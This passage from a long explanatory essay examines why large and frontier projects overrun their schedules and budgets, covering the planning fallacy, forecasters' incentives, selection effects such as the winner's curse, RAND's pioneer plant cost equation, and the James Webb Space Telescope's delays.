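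It is also unclear why the linking worked. The students had to imagine a slower course of events as well as consider their past, and imagining it might have been enough. Students in the study said they typically finished about a day before a deadline, but even the third group predicted finishing this assignment about four days before, so its members were not just copying their usual pattern.

### Forecasts by people who are not doing the work

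People are less optimistic about other people's work. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked another 123 students to predict when members of the first tutorial group would finish. These observers saw each member's forecast along with that person's plans, past record or both. They predicted an average of 8.5 days, while the members themselves had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The observers overestimated by 1.7 days, slightly more than the 1.3 days by which the members had underestimated.

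Observers who saw only the plans and the forecast still predicted 8.0 days, so knowing the person's record explains little of the difference. Between 34% and 59% of observers, depending on what they had been shown, mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the people doing the work.

This suggests that asking outsiders could give a project less optimistic dates, though not necessarily more accurate ones. GAO's simulation of the Las Vegas hospital shows that professional outsiders can also be too pessimistic.

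### The possibility that people misremember

In 2005 the psychologists Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult the past when they forecast, but remember tasks as having taken less time than they did. Someone who remembers a three-hour job as taking two hours would allow two hours for the next one. Strictly speaking, that would not be a planning fallacy, because the person does not know how long the earlier job took.

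Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that memories and forecasts were wrong in similar ways. People's experience with a task and how long they waited before estimating it affected both alike. The tendency to underestimate disappeared when the task was new to them, as one would expect if underestimation comes from faulty memories.

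Whether people overestimate or underestimate how long a task takes also depends on its length. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting between one and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks under two minutes and underestimate longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. People are therefore not optimistic about every task, but few tasks in an engineering schedule take under two minutes.

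If memory is at fault, telling people the real durations should help. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) found that it did in all three experiments. In two, the researchers told students how long they themselves had taken on an earlier task of counting paper or writing an essay. In the third, they told people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades how long others had taken on average.

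However, faulty memory does not explain the optimism in the tutorial experiment. Students finished the tutorial much earlier than they said they usually finished such work, so if they misremembered their past work, they did so in the pessimistic direction.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments measured different things. Roy and colleagues studied how long people spend on a task, while Buehler and colleagues studied when they finish it, which also depends on when they start and what interrupts them. The students took a week to finish an hour's tutorial because they did other things first. People could misremember how long a task took and also ignore what they know about their habits.

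Organisations can rely on records instead of memory, but even accurate records can make planners too optimistic. A planner who looked up how late NASA's projects were against their replacement baselines, instead of their original ones, would underestimate the delays.

### Professional estimates

Professionals make errors similar to those students make. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long overhauling power station equipment would take. The engineers made those forecasts in groups, and discussion may make forecasts worse. The British Psychological Society describes a 2005 study by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin in which people who estimated times together focused on encouraging facts, such as how able their team-mates seemed. The researchers suggested combining individual forecasts instead.

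The evidence from software is more mixed. The median task in Bernhardsson's records took exactly as long as estimated, but it would have run late if developers were generally optimistic. The software projects Little studied ran late on average, but a few very late tasks can cause that even when most estimates are accurate.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial shows that experienced professionals can misjudge their speed even just after doing the work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then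 randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. On a task that needed 100 minutes without AI, they would have forecast 76 minutes with it, taken 119 and believed afterwards that they had taken 80. If their estimate of the time without AI was accurate, the slippage factor is about 1.6.

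The developers had recorded their time on every task, so they had the information they needed to correct their impression. But they never did the same task both with and without AI, which made its effect hard to notice. Like the thesis students, they were much better at judging which tasks would take longer than others. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

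The trial tested beliefs about a tool rather than optimism about a whole project, but frontier projects often depend on similar beliefs, such as that a new manufacturing method will save months. Outside experts also overestimated the savings. Economists forecast 39% and machine learning researchers 38%, both higher than the forecast of the people doing the work.

The slowdown result is out of date, because AI tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Both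 uncertainty ranges included zero, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

The developers' forecasts in the second experiment were somewhat useful. An outside analyst, TFD, estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

Later evidence shows much larger gains. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's model Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to match what people using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

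People's own estimates are still a doubtful measure of such gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. METR suspects this is because its staff knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own gains.

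### How far the findings apply to large projects

The experiments show that people can sincerely forecast dates that are too early, even when they have no customer to win over. Project managers are subject to the same habits of thought, and researchers have found the planning fallacy in work tasks as well as student ones, so it would be surprising if engineering teams were immune. It is harder to say how much of their lateness the fallacy explains.

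The slippage factors in the student experiments ranged from about 1.2 for the school projects and the tutorial to 1.8 for the tasks planned for the coming week. RAND's weapon systems averaged 1.5, which falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence of a common cause. Students who put off an hour's work until the deadline approaches are also a poor model for a team that works on one spacecraft full time. The thesis is a closer comparison, since it takes months and the student cannot foresee every step, but it is still one person's work.

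Large projects also have safeguards that students lack, including written records, schedule reserves and outside reviewers. If overruns came mainly from optimism, those safeguards should reduce them considerably. The safeguards may have helped OPG finish its Darlington refurbishment early, but its new reactor still fell behind schedule.

Project planners get fewer chances than students to learn from their mistakes. A student finds out within weeks that a forecast was wrong, whereas an engineer may wait ten years and have changed jobs by then. Even quick feedback doesn't guarantee improvement. Buehler and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people planning errands in an imaginary town kept overestimating how much they could do, despite being told repeatedly that they had failed.

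Optimism alone does not easily explain the effect of novelty. At both drug companies that Mansfield's team studied, new products overran their schedules by more than changes to existing products did. If planners were equally optimistic about everything, the overruns should be similar. Kahneman and Tversky's argument could explain the difference, since a new drug seems more unusual and so gives planners more excuse to ignore the record of past projects. But Roy and Christenfeld found that people stopped underestimating when a task was new to them.

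Laboratory tasks cannot settle whether optimism makes frontier projects late, because the tasks are new only to the person doing them. The experimenters already know exactly what counting a stack of paper involves. On a frontier project, a late finish could reflect either optimism or work that nobody knew would be needed, such as developing a new alloy.

Sincere optimism can also depend on rewards. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people underestimate how much work a task will take partly because they enjoy expecting it to be easy. In the experiments it reviews, paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy, and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. A contractor's engineers who will earn a bonus for early delivery may therefore come to believe in an early date without anyone intending to mislead the customer.

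## The case that incentives and selection keep estimates low

Contractors have a reason to quote a date they know is too early if it helps them win the work and the penalty for missing it is small. Low estimates can also come from estimators who are honest and right on average, because customers tend to choose the projects and bids whose figures happen to be too low. Nearly all the evidence for these two mechanisms concerns cost, not time.

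### What a contractor gains from a low estimate

Marshall and Meckling thought the optimism in weapon estimates was easy to understand. Contractors wanted the military to accept their proposals, and the military wanted the Department of Defense and Congress to support them. Most military projects also used cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, so contractors lost very little by understating the cost.

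Suppose a contractor would earn an $8 million fee whatever the work costs, and that a realistic estimate has a 20% chance of winning the contract while a low one has a 50% chance. Quoting the low figure raises the contractor's expected fee from $1.6 million to $4 million. If the low figure is certain to lead to an overrun, the realistic estimate has the higher expected return only if the penalty for overrunning is more than $4.8 million, or 60% of the fee.

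Marshall and Meckling wrote that the actual penalties for optimism were generally small, and that contractors faced heavier penalties for missing performance requirements than for being late or over budget.

The American military still has reasons to commit to weapons early, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The budget process requires officials to secure long-term funding for a weapon before they know what the military needs. Officials also have an incentive to award large development contracts and commit the money quickly, so that it is not "lost" to another programme. GAO gives the example of an augmented-reality headset for soldiers as a case of waste. The Army has tried to acquire one three times in eight years and still has no operational version, and nearly 10,000 headsets from the first two versions are going into storage.

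GAO's account explains why officials start programmes before anyone can estimate them well, but it is not evidence that anyone knowingly quoted a wrong figure.

### Were the transport forecasts honest?

The best-known accusation of dishonesty concerns transport projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the construction costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels with the estimates available when governments or investors decided to build. After adjustment for inflation, 86% of the projects cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%.

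Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued by elimination. Honest technical errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improve, but most of the errors were underestimates and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. They thought optimism should also fade as a profession learns from its mistakes. They concluded that promoters, out of self-interest, deliberately understated costs to get projects approved. They called this lying, and it is now known as strategic misrepresentation.

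Their most direct evidence came from an earlier researcher, Wachs, who had interviewed planners, engineers and economists involved in American public transport plans. Interviewees told Wachs that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated cost and raised its forecast passenger numbers for an elected official who wanted it built. This shows that some forecasters lied, but Wachs had studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial.

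The size of the overruns also varied in a way that fits the theory. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than estimated and road projects 20% more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that American states receive most of their highway money by formula, whereas rail projects more often have to win a public vote, which gives their promoters more reason to understate costs. But railways may also be harder to estimate than roads, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

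The argument by elimination is weaker than the interviews. The laboratory studies of errand planning showed that people do not reliably learn from missed forecasts. Honest planners who quote the most likely cost will also underestimate more often than not, because costs are skewed in the same way as durations. However, this skew cannot be the whole explanation. For a lognormal cost to exceed its most likely value 86% of the time, sigma would have to be about 1.1, and the average project would then cost nearly six times its estimate instead of 1.28 times.

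Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof of lying, and they called for interviews with forecasters on many more projects. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) still ranks strategic misrepresentation first among the biases affecting very large projects, though it says honest misjudgement is probably present too.

### How choosing the lowest bid creates an overrun

Marshall and Meckling expected large errors in an age of rapid technological change, but they couldn't see why so much of the error was bias (estimates that were too low on average) instead of scatter (estimates that were too high about as often as too low). Selection may explain this, because it turns scatter into bias.

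Suppose five companies bid for a job that will cost $100 million whoever does it. Each bids its honest estimate. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20 million, so the bids are right on average. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is expected to fall 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The expected lowest bid is therefore

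100 − 1.16 × 20 = $77 million

which is 23% too low. A customer who accepts a bid of $77 million and ends up paying $100 million has an overrun of 30%.

The lowest of the five bids wins, so the winning bid is too high only if all five are, which happens one time in 32. The four losing bids average about $106 million, but nobody builds the project at those prices, so the records contain only the winning bid, which is almost always too low.

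Economists call this the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Under a cost-plus contract, the customer pays for the winning bidder's error.

The effect grows with the uncertainty of the estimates:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Expected lowest of five bids | Overrun if the job costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
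| 10% of true cost | $88 million | 13% |
| 20% | $77 million | 30% |
| 30% | $65 million | 54% |
| 40% | $53 million | 87% |

Selection should matter more in frontier work, where estimates are least certain. *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1986) derives this result for decisions about whether to build a first-of-a-kind project. Under certain conditions, even an unbiased estimating method produces underestimates for the projects that get built, and the apparent bias grows as costs become more uncertain. The paper notes that overruns on private first-of-a-kind projects are almost as large and common as those on defence contracts, so cost-plus contracting and military budgets cannot be the only cause.

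Two features of frontier work reduce the effect. Often only a few companies can bid, and with two bidders instead of five, the overrun in the example falls from 30% to 13%. Bidders may also share mistaken assumptions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overrun with five bidders is about 20%. For example, if no bidder foresees that a new alloy will need two years of development, all five bids are too low whichever one the customer chooses, so selection does not cause that part of the overrun.

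### Choosing between projects

Selection can operate even when there is only one bidder, because a sponsor also has to choose which projects to fund. Suppose that comparable projects cost $100 million on average, and one has an estimate of $70 million. It may really be cheaper, or its estimators may have missed something. If the true costs and the errors both follow normal distributions, the share of the $30 million gap that one should expect to be error is

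variance of the errors / (variance of the errors + variance of the true costs)

Suppose a project is estimated at $70 million and similar projects cost $100 million on average. If true costs and estimating errors both have a standard deviation of $20 million, half of the $30 million gap is, on average, error. The project's expected cost is then $85 million, an overrun of 21%. For a frontier project whose errors have a standard deviation of $40 million, four fifths of the gap is error on average, so the expected cost is $94 million, an overrun of 34%.

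Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) argued in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that biased results do not show that the forecasts were biased. They proved that if forecasts of a project's payoff are unbiased but uncertain, and more favorable forecasts make approval more likely, the approved projects will on average return less than forecast. This holds even if forecasts have only some influence on approval.

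To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's national investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to create forecasts, and selected the 100 proposals with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast. At 50%, they cost about 30% more. Overruns grew with tougher competition, reaching almost 40% in a larger pool where the standard deviation was 40% and only one proposal in ten was selected.

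Selection alone could produce average cost overruns in the range found by 21 earlier studies, which was zero to 50%. This depends on how uncertain the forecasts are, which is hard to measure because nobody learns what the rejected projects would have cost. Eliasson and Fosgerau concluded that they had refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accepted that substantial evidence of deliberate deception exists.

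They also suggested a test that needs data only on completed projects. If selection is responsible and each forecast is the true payoff plus an error, forecasts should be most inflated for the projects that turn out worst. But the promoters of poor projects also have the most reason to lie, so that pattern would not rule out deception.

Demanding a higher forecast return increases a sponsor's disappointment, because the projects that pass tend to have more overoptimistic forecasts. Those projects are still better on average, so a sponsor should keep using forecasts to choose between projects, but should not expect the chosen ones to match their forecasts.

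### When the choice is really made

Later Swedish data show that the strength of this case depends on when a project becomes hard to stop. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed transport projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Even after adjustment for rising construction prices, estimates grew by almost 60% on average before the projects were ready to start. Half grew by 20% or less, and a minority with very large increases pulled up the average. Costs grew little after the final go-ahead. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost averaged 4% above the go-ahead estimate.

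The government can drop a project at any of several stages as its estimate improves, but it seldom does, so what gets built depends on the early estimates, which are the least certain. GAO describes American weapon programmes similarly.

Eliasson doubts that the agency preparing the Swedish estimates has much reason to understate them, because its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. Others do, such as a town that wants a railway station. Once the project is safe from cancellation, the town can also demand additions in return for its cooperation, which raises the cost further. Eliasson thinks it may be impossible to work out how much of the cost growth comes from each of optimism, misrepresentation and selection.

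### Software developers who all did the same work

In most construction data, only the winning bidder does the work, so the losing estimates cannot be checked against results. Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, avoided this problem with an experiment in which software professionals estimated a set of tasks and then completed them, so both high and low estimates could be checked. The study measured effort in hours of work, not cost or completion dates. Jørgensen concluded that selection bias could explain much of the overrun in software projects, and found that few software suppliers were aware of it.

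Jørgensen's slides for a talk, *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*, describe a study in which twenty developers each estimated and completed the same five tasks. The lower the estimate, the greater the risk of an overrun. The slides also cover nearly 800,000 small projects from an online marketplace. Among suppliers of equal skill, choosing a bid 25% below the average price was associated with a 9% higher probability of failure, meaning that the project was cancelled or the client rated the result as poor or worse. Some of those failures may have causes other than underestimation, since a supplier working for a low price may also take less care.

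Jørgensen also cites a review finding that in-house software projects, where no supplier has to win a bid, have no effort overrun on average. If developers were generally too optimistic, in-house projects should overrun too. But in-house teams may be doing more familiar work, and a department competing for its company's budget can face much the same selection as an outside supplier.

### From low prices to early dates

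The five-bid calculation applies directly to schedules if the customer chooses the earliest promised date. With errors of 20%, the winning schedule would be 23% too short, which gives a slippage factor of 1.3.

Customers who choose on price alone will also tend to get dates that are too early, because a bidder who forgets a task leaves out both its cost and its duration. If errors in cost and time are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of the five bids will understate the duration by about 12%, for a slippage factor of 1.13. The average for RAND's ten weapon systems was much higher, at 1.5. Selection on price could account for delays of that size only if the errors were much larger or more strongly correlated.

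### Hirschman's defence of underestimating

Some forecasters told Wachs that they kept estimates low for the public's benefit, because a generous budget would encourage contractors to spend it all. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that a project with a falsely low estimate may displace a better one, which wastes more money than the tight budget saves.

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a more ambitious defence in a 1967 book based on 11 development projects, most of them in infrastructure. He argued that planners underestimate difficulties but also underestimate their own ability to solve them. If they foresaw the difficulties, they would never start. Instead, they commit themselves, run into trouble and find solutions that make the project worthwhile. He called this the "hiding hand", a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand. Planners added to this effect by pretending that a new project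 was a simple copy of one that had succeeded elsewhere.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested this on a much larger set of infrastructure projects. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. They had data on both for 327 projects, measuring costs by construction cost and benefits by first-year use, such as traffic or power generated. On average, costs were 53% above forecast and benefits 11% below. Only 22% of the projects fitted Hirschman's pattern. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but had benefits 90% above forecast.

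Critics objected that a project's wider effects on an economy may take years to appear. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) answered with a review of transport projects, which found that such effects, where they exist, typically add 10% to 20% to the benefits. That is too little to make up the shortfall in most projects that have one. Flyvbjerg's measured costs and benefits are also better evidence than a survey by one critic, Ika, who found Hirschman's pattern four times as common as the opposite among 161 World Bank projects. Ika asked supervisors to rate projects from memory on a seven-point scale and counted the middle score as a success.

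This is a fair test of Hirschman's claim that unexpected benefits usually make up for unexpected costs, and the claim fails. But the test does not show that the other 78% of projects were mistakes. A project forecast to return $3 of benefits for every $1 of cost would still return about $1.75 if its forecasts were off by the sample's average errors. The pattern of high costs and low benefits also does not prove that planners were biased, because Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation produced the same pattern from unbiased forecasts.

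A planner with accurate figures would have approved that project anyway, so the low estimate helped only if the planner was too timid to accept a return of $1.75. Hirschman believed many planners were that timid, especially in poor countries. Testing this would require knowing which worthwhile projects planners turned down after seeing an honest estimate.

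## The case that new technology hides work until it is done

An honest estimator with nothing to gain from a low figure can still leave out much of the work on a frontier project, because engineers discover some tasks only when they build, test or connect something for the first time. Suppose a new chemical plant turns out to produce an impurity that corrodes the pipes downstream. The plant then needs a unit to remove the impurity and pipes made of a more expensive alloy. The estimate included neither, because nobody knew they would be needed.

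A weapon's cost estimate can be wrong because the estimator mispriced the original design or because engineers later changed it. Marshall and Meckling believed that design changes usually caused the larger error for major military equipment, though they had no way to measure the two separately. For example, an accurate price for a guidance system meant to weigh a few hundred pounds is of little use if the finished system weighs a ton.

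Their figures give this belief some support. They thought mispricing explained almost all of the cost growth in cargo and tanker aircraft, which averaged a factor of 1.2. If mispricing was no worse for missiles, whose costs grew by a factor of 6.4 or 4.1, design changes must have multiplied missile costs by between three and five. That probably overstates the effect, because a part nobody has made before is also harder to price. Some of the changes were also the customer's choice, such as extra equipment to counter better enemy defences, rather than work that new technology had hidden.

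### Problems that a plan cannot allow for

Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002) formalized the argument in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*. In their model, a project's payoff depends on the team's actions and on the state of the world, meaning every outside fact that affects the result, such as whether a seal will hold. The team plans using its own picture of which states are possible and what its actions would do in each.

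If the team's picture of the project includes everything that matters, ordinary planning works, even when the team knows only probabilities. The team can decide in advance what to do if a test fails, but it cannot plan a response to a situation it has not imagined. In later work the three researchers call this unforeseeable uncertainty, which corresponds to an unknown unknown.

Suppose engineers think a new seal has a 10% chance of leaking in its test, which would delay the project by two months. The expected delay is 0.2 months. But the seal also has a 10% chance of cracking after a year of use, which nobody has thought of and which would take 12 months to fix. The true expected delay is 1.4 months, seven times the engineers' estimate, and better data on leaks would not correct the error.

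Pich, Loch and De Meyer distinguish unforeseeable uncertainty from complexity, in which the team may know all the relevant facts but cannot predict the results of its actions because so many of those facts interact. For projects with unforeseeable uncertainty, they recommend revising the plan as surprises arrive, or trying several solutions at once and keeping the best.

Their theory explains how a careful plan can leave work out. A manager who has to commit to a budget or a date also needs to know how much work is missing, which has to be estimated from data.

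### Forty pioneer plants

The most detailed data come from RAND's *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), which analysed 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants built in the United States and Canada. Most used some unproven technology, and a few were standard plants included for comparison. The researchers had 106 usable cost estimates for 40 of the plants, made at various stages of the projects. They cover the cost of building the plants, not the time it took.

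Merrow and colleagues separated the customer's changes from the engineers', which Marshall and Meckling could not do. They adjusted the estimates whenever a company had chosen to alter what the plant would make or how much. They also removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and other events that an estimator could not have predicted. They did not adjust for changes that engineers had to make to get the plant to work.

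Companies often blamed those outside events for their overruns. The average estimate fell about 27% short of the actual cost, but the events accounted for only about a quarter of that shortfall. Merrow and colleagues had expected the new environmental and safety rules of the 1970s to be a major cause, but they found that estimators had correctly anticipated most of those rules.

The table shows the cost-growth ratio (estimated cost divided by actual cost) after these adjustments, along with the accuracy that planners usually assumed.

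| When the company made the estimate | Estimates | Assumed accuracy | Average ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 7 | ±40% | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Before the project was fully defined | 18 | ±30% | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| At the end of project definition | 30 | ±20% | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| With at least 30% of engineering done | 27 | ±10% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| With engineering nearly complete | 24 | ±5% | 0.93 | 0.08 |

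The earliest estimates averaged about half the final cost. At every stage, the average estimate fell below the range that planners assumed. For instance, estimates "accurate to within 40%" should have been at least 60% of the actual cost, but they averaged 49%.

### The equation

Merrow and colleagues then looked for facts about each plant that would predict how far its estimates fell short. They used regression, which finds the weights that best fit a set of data. Their final equation is

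ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297*N* − 0.02125*I* − 0.01137*S* + 0.00111*C* − *wD*

where *w* is 0.06361 if the process is still in research and development and 0.04011 once engineers have proven it at or near commercial scale. The other letters stand for:

| Variable | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, new technology | Share of the estimated cost that is for technology not yet in commercial use | 0 to 100% |
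| *I*, impurities | How much trouble the build-up of impurities caused during development | 0 (none) to 5 (major) |
| *S*, steps | Number of linked process steps in the plant | 1 upwards |
| *C*, inclusiveness | Share of three easily forgotten items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks and parts, and staff costs before opening | 0 to 100% |
| *D*, definition | How little the company has settled about the engineering and the site | 2 (fully defined) to 8 (undefined) |

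The definition score is the sum of an engineering grade and the average of four site grades, which cover layout, soil and water conditions, environmental requirements, and health and safety requirements. Each grade ranges from 1 to 4.

Each variable has a plausible reason to matter. New technology brings surprises, and a plant with more steps gives the estimator more to overlook. Impurities can build up when a plant recycles its materials, and may then corrode the equipment. The three items in the inclusiveness score are probably too minor to matter much themselves, but an estimator who remembers them was probably thorough elsewhere.

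Poor definition lowers estimates partly because estimators leave out whatever nobody has specified yet. They may also price a hypothetical site, which nearly always turns out to be cheaper than a real one. Merrow and colleagues call this the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome". Definition has a larger effect while the process is still in research and development, perhaps because engineers cannot fully plan a plant around a process they do not yet understand.

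The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratios. Its predictions were within 10 percentage points of the actual ratio for 88 of the 106 estimates, and within 17 points for all of them.

Here is the calculation for two hypothetical plants, one novel and at an early stage, the other standard and well defined:

| | Novel plant | Effect on ratio | Standard plant | Effect on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
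| Starting value | | 1.122 | | 1.122 |
| New technology | 60% | −0.178 | 0% | 0 |
| Impurities | 4 | −0.085 | 1 | −0.021 |
| Steps | 8 | −0.091 | 6 | −0.068 |
| Inclusiveness | 33% | +0.037 | 33% | +0.037 |
| Definition | 6, still in R&D | −0.382 | 3, proven process | −0.120 |
| **Predicted ratio** | | **0.42** | | **0.95** |
| **Actual cost ÷ estimate** | | **2.4** | | **1.05** |

Half of the gap between the two plants comes from the definition score and the stage of the process. If the company fully defined the novel plant and proved its process near commercial scale, the predicted ratio would rise to 0.72, and the plant would cost about 1.4 times its estimate instead of 2.4 times. More planning and development would remove most of the predicted overrun but leave a substantial one. If the standard plant were defined as poorly as the novel one, with a definition score of 6, it would cost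 only 1.2 times its estimate.

These predictions are rough. The equation's standard error is 0.083, so two standard errors either side of 0.42 gives a range of 0.26 to 0.59. The novel plant could cost from 1.7 to 3.9 times its estimate.

### Unforeseen problems with a predictable total

The engineers on these projects did not foresee the particular problems that raised costs. Merrow and colleagues note that such problems often look obvious afterwards ("Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete"). But their combined cost was largely predictable from how novel the plant was and how little of it the company had defined. An estimator who could not have foreseen the cleaning unit or the alloy could still have known that the estimate was probably far too low, and roughly by how much.

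Planners therefore have a good excuse for leaving out a particular task that nobody could have foreseen, but a poor one for setting a budget that assumes no such tasks will come up.

Most companies had not learned to make this correction. Merrow and colleagues found no improvement in estimates over the roughly 12 years their data covered. They suggested that companies mostly built standard plants, for which the usual methods worked reasonably well, and that many did not keep the records that would have revealed the pattern. After a bad project, investigators often found the immediate cause and concluded that it would not recur, much as Buehler's students treated each late assignment as a special case. Hidden work can explain why the first few estimates were too low, but not why companies kept repeating the mistake.

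Some companies allowed for this hidden work indirectly. Chemical and oil companies commonly required a forecast after-tax return of 25% to 40% before building a plant with unproven technology.

### How far to trust the equation

The 83% figure describes how well the equation fits the plants that Merrow and colleagues used to create it. The equation would probably fit other plants less well. Merrow and colleagues had about 400 items of data on each plant and tried many combinations before choosing these variables, which made a good fit by chance more likely. The 106 estimates came from only 40 plants, and estimates for the same plant are not independent evidence. Engineers rated the impurity problems after the plants were built, when they knew how much trouble there had been, so the same score may be harder to assign in advance.

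A proper test would apply the equation to new plants when companies first estimate their costs, then compare the predictions with the final costs. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains how to apply the equation to other plants, but that does not show that it works on them. The companies gave RAND their data in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily check even the original result.

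The general pattern is better supported than the exact weights. More novel projects also overran by more among the weapons that Marshall and Meckling studied and the drugs that Mansfield's team studied.

The pattern could have causes other than hidden work. Merrow and colleagues pointed out that a vague design gives an optimistic estimator more freedom to assume the best. Selection could also contribute, because the data cover only plants that companies decided to build, and early estimates for novel plants are the most uncertain. Incentives played some part too. In several cases managers rejected an estimate as too high and told the estimators to reduce it, and the reduced figures were usually even further from the actual cost. The researchers left those estimates out, so their results understate the effect of pressure from managers.

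### When the plants started up

Some problems stayed hidden until the plant was running. A process plant normally produces 85% to 95% of its design capacity once it is running steadily. The 43 plants for which Merrow and colleagues had production records averaged 72% of design capacity in the second six months after start-up. Ten produced half their capacity or less, and companies reported losing money on most of the plants whose capacity they permanently downgraded.

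Plants with new process steps also ran further below capacity. The nine plants with none averaged 94%, and the other 34 averaged 66%. In a second equation, with an R-squared of 0.90, each new step lowers predicted output by about 10 percentage points of capacity. Output was also lower in plants that processed solids and in those where waste handling had caused trouble during development.

The remaining variable in that equation is the share of a plant's heat and mass balances that come from earlier plants. These balances are equations for the energy and material entering and leaving each step, and engineers use them to choose the size of each piece of equipment. If only the last of ten steps is new, nearly all the balances can come from earlier plants. If the first step is new, every later calculation depends on a guess about what will come out of it. When that guess is wrong, engineers may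 have to replace equipment even in later steps that they understand well. The equation predicts that a plant whose balances all came from earlier plants would produce 33 percentage points more of its capacity than a plant where none did.

Merrow and colleagues also expected trouble when engineers combined proven steps in a new way, but they found no clear effect on cost or output. This is evidence that new combinations of familiar parts are not a major source of hidden work, at least in chemical plants. The trouble in these plants came mainly from steps that were themselves new.

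### From design changes to late dates

RAND's equations predict cost and output, not completion dates. The novel plant in the example might cost 2.4 times its estimate, but it would not necessarily take 2.4 times as long as planned.

Outside events may matter more for schedules than for costs. Merrow and colleagues wrote that design errors rarely held up construction. The most common causes of delay were late deliveries, labour shortages, low productivity, bad weather and strikes. Design problems usually showed up later, during start-up. Companies planned an average of about three and a half months for this stage, but it took seven. Most plants finished within four months, but a few took far longer, and the slowest took 34. The owners of several plants with the longest schedule overruns had tried to speed up the early stages.

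Getting a new plant to run well can take even longer. Hess (1985) concluded in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that the basic performance problems of an innovative process plant typically take four or five years to solve.

A design change causes more delay the later it comes. On paper, engineers can correct a pump that is too small in a few days. Once the pump is in place, they have to order a new one, wait for it, remove the old one and repeat the tests. Some of the repeated work will also be wrong, so the delays build on each other. If a team has to redo a share *r* of everything it does, including the repeats, the total amount of work is

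1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

times the amount planned. If a quarter of the work needs redoing, the project takes a third longer, assuming the team works at a steady rate. If half of it does, the project takes twice as long. A share of one third gives a slippage factor of 1.5, the average for RAND's ten weapon systems, though nobody recorded how much of the work on those systems was repeated.

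### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA's James Webb Space Telescope is a well-documented case of unforeseen problems delaying a project. The telescope observes infrared light, so it has to stay very cold behind a large sunshield that unfolds in space. Engineers had almost no experience with anything like this sunshield.

In 2011 NASA set a launch date of October 2018 for the James Webb Space Telescope. Between September 2017 and June 2018 it postponed the launch three times, first to spring 2019, then to May 2020 and finally to 30 March 2021. The Space Review (2018) pointed out that the telescope was then further from launch than NASA had believed nine months earlier.

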